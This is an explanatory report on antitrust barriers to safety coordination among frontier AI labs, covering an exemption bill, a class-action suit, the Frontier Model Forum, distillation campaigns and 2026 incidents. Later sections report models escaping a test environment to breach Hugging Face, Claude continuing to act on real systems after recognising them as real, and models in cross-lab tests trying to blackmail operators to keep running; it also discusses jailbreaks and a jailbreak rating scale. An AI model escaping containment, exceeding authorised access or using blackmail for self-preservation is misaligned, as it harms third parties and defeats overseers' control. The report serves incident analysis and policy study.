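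AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors away, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request was broader than the Schiff-Banks bill, and in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against copying by foreign labs, according to Just Security. The administration may therefore be open to protecting some information sharing while opposing a joint slowdown.

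The moat accusation is only partly right about delays. If three leading labs stopped training new models, newcomers would have time to catch up. But the bill would also let labs restrict release while they continued to train, so they could use their best models internally while startups that build products on those models had to wait. Cruz and Hawley would have good reason to worry about a long agreement of that kind.

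Wider Senate talks on AI safety legislation had also stalled by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. By early December, no vote on S. 5105 had been reported in either chamber. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

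### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their main allegation is that the companies reached an agreement largely in public (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably to Amodei's proposals the day he published them. The plaintiffs also allege that coordination began months earlier (Eastman, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026).

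The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay every month partly because they expect the models to keep improving, and that they get less for the same price if the four main rivals agree to improve the models more slowly than competition would require. Antitrust law recognizes lower quality as a harm, so the plaintiffs would not have to show that prices had risen.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between these companies governed its safety. Rowley agrees with Amodei that AI is dangerous but doesn't trust the companies to decide among themselves how to slow it down.

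The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Four executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged deal as a public commitment to "pace the frontier", which leaves open who would slow down, when and by how much. The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a judge to infer an agreement from a shared proposal and the distributors' later conduct. But those distributors had imposed the restrictions, while the AI companies had had only six days to act.

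Altman's reply could help either side. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin work on safety. The plaintiffs can present this as a decision to go ahead with the pact. OpenAI can reply that Altman was describing work that any company is free to do alone.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement caused the harm. In 2025 the appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a case over competing hotels' use of the same pricing software. Writing for the court in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025) said the law requires a causal link between an agreement and the restraint on competition. The parallel isn't exact, because the hotels had separate contracts with a supplier and Buist alleges a deal among rivals. Still, a lab can have its own reasons to slow down.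 A week after the plaintiffs sued, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training because its AI agents had escaped a secure test environment. The plaintiffs could not simply attribute that pause to the alleged deal.

Damages would be difficult to calculate too. A subscriber would have to show what model the company would otherwise have released, when, and how much more it would have been worth. Suppose a jury decided that a three-month delay had cost each subscriber $2 a month. Each would have lost $6, which the law would triple to $18, so ten million subscribers would be owed $180 million. A company's lawyers may therefore take even a weak case seriously.

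No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. Companies in this position usually start by asking the judge to dismiss the case, which would test whether the public statements could amount to an agreement. The Schiff-Banks bill might not have helped them much even if it had been law in September. It covers a joint delay only if the companies first notify the Justice Department of a specific risk and the scope of the restriction, and an exchange of public statements would not meet that condition.

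### Exemption, guidance or neither

Schnabel and Crane argue for the bill in Just Security. They accept that some sharing is probably already lawful, but say companies need to know this before an emergency. They cite a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that cautious company lawyers would not let ordinary employees cooperate much without guidance or a safe harbor. In their view, the 2015 cybersecurity exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer. Smaller companies could benefit most, because they have fewer lawyers and do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

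They also give a good example of a delay that might serve the public. A recent executive order asked labs to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Suppose several labs thought 90 days would be safer. Each might wait if the others did, but none would want to lose two months of sales alone. Current law would treat an agreement to wait as a likely output restraint, even if government testers wanted the extra time. Felstead had raised a similar problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), which examines whether antitrust law would prevent the kind of verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

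Schnabel and Crane disclose that their organization, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. They are probably too confident that its safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". The department would receive a secret notice written by the companies, and its antitrust lawyers would have to judge a technical claim about a model they had never tested. Customers might never learn of the delay.

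In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The strongest reason to agree is that labs can already do much of what the labs say the law prevents. They can publish warnings, share fixes for security flaws and apply for approval of a permanent channel. A company that insists on an exemption first has an excuse to stay silent, and if Congress grants it, the company also gains protection from its customers' lawsuits. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait supports this view.

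Supervised talks could reduce the antitrust risk of useful contact between labs without a change in the law. An outside antitrust lawyer could approve the agenda, keep a record and interrupt anyone who mentioned a launch date. But supervision would not give the labs immunity if they agreed to delay their models. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the Supreme Court held that officials' approval did not protect oil companies from antitrust liability, because Congress had not authorized it. Hanley and Rao's approach is therefore better suited to sharing warnings than to agreeing on joint delays.

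Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed an exemption, but many of them wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of companies setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. A third thought labs could work through a standard-setting body under existing law. One expert preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives would not keep people safe. At least one was open to an exemption because explicit coordination without clear rules could gradually lead companies into anticompetitive conduct.

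The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, so the answers are better evidence about joint delays than about warnings. An expert who would never exempt a three-month pause might not object to protecting a phone call warning about biological weapons.

Agency guidance could arrive sooner than a law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could state that they will not challenge urgent warnings about listed dangers, much as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organizations with different political outlooks have asked the agencies for guidance on AI. But guidance would not have stopped the Buist plaintiffs from suing, and Congress still passed the cybersecurity exemption 20 months after the 2014 statement. At METR's estimated pace, the time horizon of AI models would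 grow almost fiftyfold in another 20 months.

Congress could separate S. 5105's protection for safety warnings from its protection for joint delays. Protecting warnings would do customers little harm, because most warnings are probably legal and do not reduce what any lab sells. Even an opponent of joint delays could vote for it. A joint delay takes something away from customers, so it calls for stricter conditions than the bill contains. Congress could limit each delay to 30 days unless the companies file a new notice. It could also let government AI testers see the evidence and make the notice public once the danger has passed, so that subscribers know why they waited.

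## What channels do AI developers have today?

Labs can already exchange some warnings without waiting for Congress or the antitrust agencies. Six of them have shared information confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models directly. Neither company has to use these channels in an emergency, and there is little public evidence about how fast they work.

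### The Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At first the Forum briefed researchers at rival companies on work that a member was publishing, such as OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. It also passed on several jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

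On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share more. Its staff had spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can share three categories of information:

| Category | What it covers | Invented example |
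|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to get past a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data | "This jailbreak defeats our filter on nerve agents." |
| Threats | Attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and who is behind them | "Someone using these addresses tried to steal our model." |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act on its own | "Our new model can write working browser exploits." |

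The agreement therefore covers a warning about a capability jump, at least if the new capability is dangerous enough. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and fixing a company's own weaknesses.

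None of the nine permitted uses mentions changing a launch date. A lab that postponed its own model after a warning could probably classify the delay as incident preparation or internal safety policy, but its lawyers should settle this in advance. Using a rival's warning to decide which new feature to build next would clearly break the rules.

The Forum reports that it has legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes them only in general terms. It has not said publicly whether a lab can send a warning anonymously or whether a lawyer has to approve the warning first. FS-ISAC, by contrast, publishes its operating rules, so anyone can find out when it names the bank behind a warning and who may read the message.

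### What members have shared

After eleven months, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May 2026, the Forum said the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

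This is good evidence that the companies use the channel, but weaker evidence that it could handle a capability jump, because all the specific examples concern weaknesses and safeguards. A jailbreak collection is useful whenever it arrives, and sending one doesn't reveal how strong a lab's next model will be. The Forum wrote that members had shared "the covered information", which includes capabilities of concern, but gave no example of one lab telling another that its model could do something new and dangerous.

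The Forum has not published how many warnings its members send, how long a warning takes to reach the others, or how soon they reply. It also has not said whether recipients must acknowledge a warning or act on it. GIFCT publishes the time, to the minute, at which it activates its protocol after an attack, so outsiders know that the response in San Diego took most of a day. The Forum has good reason to keep the contents of warnings secret, but publishing a yearly count and a typical response time would help an attacker very little.

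The Frontier Model Forum's newest project, a system for rating cyber jailbreaks, could make warnings quicker to understand. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score four things: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum asked for public comments on the system in late 2026, due by December 21.

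Anthropic had earlier drafted a similar scale with its Glasswing partners, from 0 to 4, with each step meant to be several times more serious than the last. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

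A lab could send a rival such a score, and the rival would know roughly how worried to be. But the scale measures only how badly a safeguard has failed, so it does not rate a new model whose safeguards are intact but whose abilities exceed what its competitors' tests can measure. The Forum has also yet to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

### Was Mythos a jump at all?

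On June 4, 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that the newest models were no "sudden jump" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). As evidence, he cited an early 2025 forecast in which researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then reached 93%. He also listed AI systems that had found unknown software flaws in 2024 and 2025, including Google's Big Sleep agent, which found about 20.

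These examples show that people could have expected models to become good at finding flaws. They are weaker evidence that people could have expected models to become good at exploiting those flaws, which is where Anthropic found the largest change in its Firefox tests. Models can improve steadily on an engineering test but go from being unable to complete an attack to being able to in a single release. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview exceeded the institute's estimate of the trend in cyber capabilities.

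The disagreement matters because a lab that regards its new model as on trend may see nothing urgent to report, even if a competitor has no safeguard ready. Meserole, however, argued that anyone surprised by the models should strengthen the existing channels. He wanted those channels to carry a few important signals instead of a mass of technical detail.

### Distillation as a test of coordination

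Distillation should be an easy problem for labs to work on together. A foreign company that distills Claude or ChatGPT without permission takes business from the American labs and copies their models' abilities without the safeguards. The labs all want to stop it, and they give up no advantage over each other by reporting it.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An outside researcher put this at 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, compares this with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model. If the three companies had equal shares, each would have obtained about 8 to 21 times as much training data as that stage used,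 which is less than the "orders of magnitude" the paper claims.

The companies behind these distillation campaigns are hard to catch. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Distillers' requests also vary, and may include having the model solve hard problems step by step, clean up training data, or grade another model's answers and explain the grades. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that legitimate customers make all of these requests too.

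CNAS sorts the evidence that could expose a campaign into four kinds:

| Evidence | What a lab can look for | How a distiller hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Requests designed to produce training data | Wording that gets past automatic filters |
| Identity | Shared payment details, new or resold accounts | Accounts bought from other people |
| Network | Where requests come from | Servers in other places, changed often |
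| Behavior | Similar requests from many accounts, sudden moves to a new model | Mixing them with ordinary customers' requests |

Each company sees only what happens on its own computers. Suppose a distiller splits 3,000 accounts evenly between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each lab might find 1,000 accounts asking an unusual number of mathematics questions and not know what to make of them. If the labs compared their records, they could discover that all 3,000 accounts used the same template and paid with the same few cards.

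Information is even more fragmented when customers use models through other companies. Amazon Web Services, for example, offers Claude but promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models, so Anthropic may be unable to see suspicious requests at all. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many companies' models, can hide a customer's identity from all of those companies.

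CNAS proposes that companies share account details, network addresses, patterns of behavior and hashes of suspicious prompts through a database like GIFCT's. A match would suggest that two companies were seeing the same campaign, and neither would have to show the other what its customers had typed. Changing a single word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, so the companies would have to hash the prompt's template or use a method that recognizes similar texts.

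Besides antitrust law, developers must contend with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what companies may disclose about their customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting a company's own rights or property, but it is unsettled how far that exception lets an industry pool information. The 2015 cybersecurity exemption also fits distillation poorly, since a distiller mostly abuses a commercial service and may never break into anything.

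### What the labs have done about it

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, according to people familiar with the work cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The labs wanted to be sure that this would not lead to an antitrust case, according to Tech Brew's account of the report. The think tank FDD (2026) predicted that antitrust law would hamper the labs.

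Meserole largely confirmed this in June. He told the subcommittee that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not yet talked about countermeasures (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). His written testimony asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation.

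Lawyers' worries about countermeasures are easier to understand than their worries about detection. A lab can tell another that it has found a suspicious template without affecting any customer. But if labs agreed on a countermeasure, such as refusing the same customers, hiding more of their models' reasoning, or offering new models only to trusted partners for the first few months, customers would get less from all of them at once.

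There is no public sign that this has changed. Just Security reported in August that the antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and that companies were still not working together to stop distillation. The 2026 bill would protect such cooperation, but Congress has not passed it. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed clearer rules.

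The distillation campaigns have apparently continued. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) described the buying of records of other people's conversations with the models, a method that shared account data might not reveal.

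Better coordination might achieve less than its supporters hope. Meserole testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6, and suggested that distillation was part of the reason. CNAS is more cautious about the size of the effect. Chinese models are strongest in science and programming, which could be because their makers distilled those skills or because they spent their limited computing power on the most profitable ones.

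Some experts also doubt that distillation deserves so much of the labs' attention. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies should favor measures such as sharing intelligence about attackers and watching for misuse, which also help against other threats. She warned that worries about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that governments and the public need to understand AI's risks.

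The distillation case is partly encouraging for warnings about capability jumps, because the labs started sharing evidence before anyone changed the law. But they went no further, even though distillation was costing them money, and a lab usually has less to gain from warning a rival about a new ability. However, the rival can respond to such a warning on its own, by running a test or adding a filter, without the joint measures that have made lawyers cautious about distillation.

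### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Labs can also deal with each other directly. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through the interface that paying developers use, and relaxed some of the filters outside the model that would have interrupted the tests. Neither had to share its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training methods.

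Anthropic mostly put the models in invented situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with harmful plans, undermine human oversight or try to avoid being replaced. It found OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed assistance with drug synthesis or planning a terrorist attack. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to keep running.

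OpenAI tested whether the Claude models obeyed their developers' instructions over users', resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or deceived people to reach a goal. The Claude models were good at prioritizing the right instructions, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They also declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more of these questions and got more wrong.

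The exercise let each company see how its models performed on tests that its own staff had not designed. The results do not reliably show what ordinary users could have obtained, because the companies had relaxed some filters. They also do not support a reliable ranking of the two companies, since each knew its own models better and the tests were not designed for exact comparison.

The two labs tested only models that customers could already use. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, almost three weeks before the results came out, so the public learned about weaknesses in models that OpenAI had already begun to replace. Testing unreleased models would better prepare a rival for a capability jump, but labs are least willing to show those models to a competitor. The pilot did not commit either company to a second round.

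It did give researchers at the two labs some practice in working together, and similar experience helped the Conficker group start quickly. It also showed that safety staff can cooperate while their companies are in a dispute. At the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would keep access open for safety testing.

### Who is outside

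SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, is the most obvious absence from the Forum. CNAS warned that leaving out any major American developer would create blind spots and make the group less credible. Just Security reported in August that the Forum also had no startups or smaller companies as members. A member could still call SpaceXAI's safety staff about a new danger, but the Forum's rules on confidentiality and permitted uses would not cover the conversation.

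The Frontier Model Forum planned in February to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and said in May that it was working on this. Its *Publications* page, which includes briefs as recent as July 31, 2026, lists no announcement of a new member since Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

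Makers of open-weight models especially need early warnings, because they cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. Meta, Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models and belong to the Forum, but many other makers of such models do not. In July 2026, technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote safety and security (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). This second group could reach developers outside the Forum, but only if someone passes urgent warnings between the two.

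Chinese labs are the hardest to include. The Forum's members would find it hard to discuss how they detect distillation with Moonshot present, and export control law may limit what technical information they can send to China. Yet Chinese labs make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the next open-weight model with a dangerous new ability may come from one of them. American labs could keep their detection methods and test data among themselves and still tell everyone, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, which ability to test for before releasing a model's weights.

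## What happened when warnings were needed in 2026?

Twice in the second half of 2026, frontier labs learned something their competitors needed to know quickly. In July they began to discover that models under test had reached real outside systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and announced them together on December 5. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement lets members share information about dangers in confidence. But the warnings they have described in public went through blog posts, a shared supplier and the US government instead.

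### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and data. An intruder was active in its internal systems from July 11 to 13, and the company disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible.

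The models belonged to OpenAI, which had deliberately reduced their safeguards to test their cyber abilities. They escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI first identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later attributed most of the activity to a research prototype that was never intended for release.

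OpenAI noticed the activity on July 19, contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21. It realized it was behind the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, as reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

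For three days after its announcement, Hugging Face was looking for an attacker whose developer had not yet noticed the attack. If it had been able to reach every lab's security team at once, it could have sent them a few technical traces and asked each to search its own logs. Hugging Face also tried to analyze the attack with frontier models, but their safety filters blocked some of the work, according to The Record. A defender's questions can look much like an attacker's, and a contact at one of the labs might have been able to lift the block.

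Others wanted details so that they could check their own tests. On July 24, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged OpenAI to share far more, "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI gave its Black Hat talk on August 5, fifteen days after it first disclosed its part.

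Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic staff began searching records of their own tests for models that had reached the internet when they should not have. They could start without waiting for the details because they knew the basic fact and already had everything else they needed in Anthropic's own files.

### The breaches in Irregular's tests

The search led to Irregular, a company that several labs pay to test their models' cyber abilities before release. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have access. When Claude came across real systems, it mostly took them for part of the exercise.

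The dates for Anthropic come from *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), and those for OpenAI come from its post on outside testing (OpenAI, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) covers Meta and Google.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's earliest incident |
| May | Google's Gemini model breaks into three companies' systems |
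| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face breach |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic has found three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account |
| August | Press reports link Meta's breach to Irregular as well |
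| September 18 | Google's breaches become public |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organization's real data. Anthropic contacted two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the access. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

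The test transcripts contained clear signs of trouble. In all four runs that affected one organization, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued. In a separate incident, a newer research model stopped on its own after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Irregular pointed out that suspicious behavior is hard to spot in a test where a model is told to behave like an attacker.

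These cases differ from the Hugging Face breach, though the two are easy to confuse because the news came out in the same few weeks. In that breach, OpenAI's models got past a barrier meant to contain them, whereas in Irregular's tests somebody had left the connection open. A lab that fixed the flaw OpenAI found could still have made Irregular's mistake.

A further case, at Britain's AI Security Institute, had a different cause. The institute deliberately gave models internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, but it did not specify what they were allowed to do there. It started the test on July 25, noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until August 3. Of the 19 events the institute identified, two involved OpenAI's model and the rest involved another lab's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6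 Sol reused an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public, so one lab's runaway test directly affected another's.

### Was it one issue?

Irregular, a testing company, maintains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all its customers' disclosures concern the same issue, which came from a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name for the scenario without realizing that it matched a real web domain. A few models targeted the real company instead of the simulated one. In September, Irregular confirmed that Google's breaches were part of the same issue, Constantin reported.

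This is right for part of the record. In both OpenAI's account and Anthropic's first incident, an invented target had a name that matched a real domain. Constantin sensibly concluded that one badly configured test mainly points to a problem with managing a supplier, while four labs independently losing control of their models would be evidence of what models can do.

But Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents took place in a different fictional scenario. Only one involved the matching name. In another, the model scanned about 9,000 online targets after failing to reach the intended one. The three companies in Google's case would also be hard to explain by a single matching name, even if one model did go to a similarly named site, as Irregular says.

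The labs' cases shared a cause if "one issue" means that Irregular's machines had internet access when the labs thought they did not. But the claim about a single scenario doesn't fit Anthropic's account. Irregular also had a reason to prefer that claim, because one mistake that it has already corrected sounds less worrying to customers than several. A warning would have needed to mention the internet access, because a lab that heard only about the matching name would have checked the names in its tests instead of every connection.

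### Who told whom

OpenAI's public post of July 21 prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic told Irregular, which told OpenAI, so the warning reached OpenAI within five days of the discovery. But neither lab's account mentions a direct message to a competitor or any use of the Forum. Anthropic addressed the other labs in one sentence of its public post of July 30, which encouraged them to carry out similar reviews. Members may have talked in the Forum without saying so, since it keeps exchanges confidential, but OpenAI credits Irregular with telling it about the problem.

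All four labs with breaches in Irregular's tests were Forum members, but a supplier's faulty test network does not clearly fit any of the three categories in the Forum's agreement. A lab could have argued that a model attacking real companies on its own was showing a capability of concern, but someone would have had to decide that during a busy weekend. The Forum could avoid the question by adding a category for accidents during testing.

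Antitrust law gave Anthropic little reason to avoid calling OpenAI directly. A warning like "Check whether your outside tests really are offline" doesn't discuss prices or products, or reveal how strong the next model will be. Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and told Irregular the following Monday. Irregular usually finishes an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours, so another lab's entire test could have run over the weekend with the connection open. None of the companies has said that a breach happened that weekend.

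Irregular was well placed to pass on the warning because it knew which labs had used the test and could tell each one about its own models without showing anyone a competitor's transcripts. This route would have failed if the labs had used different testing companies or if the problem had been in the models themselves. Irregular was also limited to warning its customers. It wrote that it had timed its public account to follow comments from "all relevant customers". That account was online by mid-August, about a month before Google's cases became public.

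Other testing companies and smaller labs therefore had to rely on Anthropic's post and press reports. Irregular has since called for clearer ways for organizations to share information, with a framework agreed in advance for sensitive evidence such as transcripts. OpenAI promised to set up clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents and to bring together testers, government institutes and rival labs.

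### What an alert in May could have prevented

If Anthropic had read its April transcripts at the time and told Irregular in mid-May, Irregular could have closed the connection about ten weeks sooner and then told its other customers. That would have stopped any later breach of the same kind. It is hard to say how many there were, because Anthropic gives a date only for its earliest incident and OpenAI gives none for the one in Irregular's test. If the incidents happened in May, as Constantin says, an alert late that month would have come after most of the damage.

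The organizations whose systems the models had entered would have gained more. They could have replaced exposed credentials and checked their data in May instead of late July. At least two of them did not know they had anything to check.

An alert about Irregular would not have closed the flaw that OpenAI's models used in July, but it might have led OpenAI to watch its tests more closely, which helps find problems sooner. The British institute spotted its problem within three days of starting the test, while OpenAI took six days after the Hugging Face breach ended and Anthropic took about three months. As far as the labs' accounts show, none of them withheld a warning in May, because none had noticed a problem. A faster channel between safety teams would not have helped until someone read the transcripts.

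The British test shows that a timely warning can fail to prevent an incident. The institute started the test four days after OpenAI's public disclosure and one day after Anthropic had found its incidents. The institute already knew that one lab's models had attacked a real company. A call from Anthropic on July 24 could have added the more specific warning that models may treat real systems as part of an exercise unless the instructions clearly rule them out. The institute later identified unclear instructions about internet use as a possible cause of its own incident.

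### The cryptographic weaknesses

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. If someone finds an easier way to solve one of these problems, engineers have to replace the cryptographic method based on it in every system that uses it, because they cannot fix the mathematics as they would a faulty program. Governments were already planning one such replacement, called post-quantum cryptography, because future quantum computers could break many current methods. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to complete the switch by 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

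The labs took their concerns to the government months before the public heard about them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics relevant to encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office. According to VandeHei, the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

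The NSA asked the labs to pause AI code-breaking work. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites anonymous sources who said that Anthropic had held off since October, Google had stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused more recently. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied. The labs responded separately to the government's request, and nobody has reported a pact between them.

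On December 2 the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch faster to post-quantum methods. The NSA (2026) explained that AI companies had reported findings that make some of today's cryptography less secure. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call within hours. The notices came out sooner than the labs had expected, according to VandeHei.

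The agencies did not say which companies made the discoveries. The Financial Times linked them to OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3, and the two labs confirmed the link in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic (2026)). They wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the labs had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The new post-quantum standards do not have the same weaknesses. Both labs decided to switch to these standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks.

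### What the labs withheld, and how people filled the gap

Neither the labs nor the agencies named the affected cryptographic methods or explained how badly the discoveries weakened them. The labs also withheld how they made the discoveries and the exact dates. They had good reason to hide how they did it, since nobody can replace cryptography across the internet in a few weeks. The case for hiding the names is weaker. Names might help a rival or a foreign government work out where to look, but without them a company can't know which of its systems to replace first.

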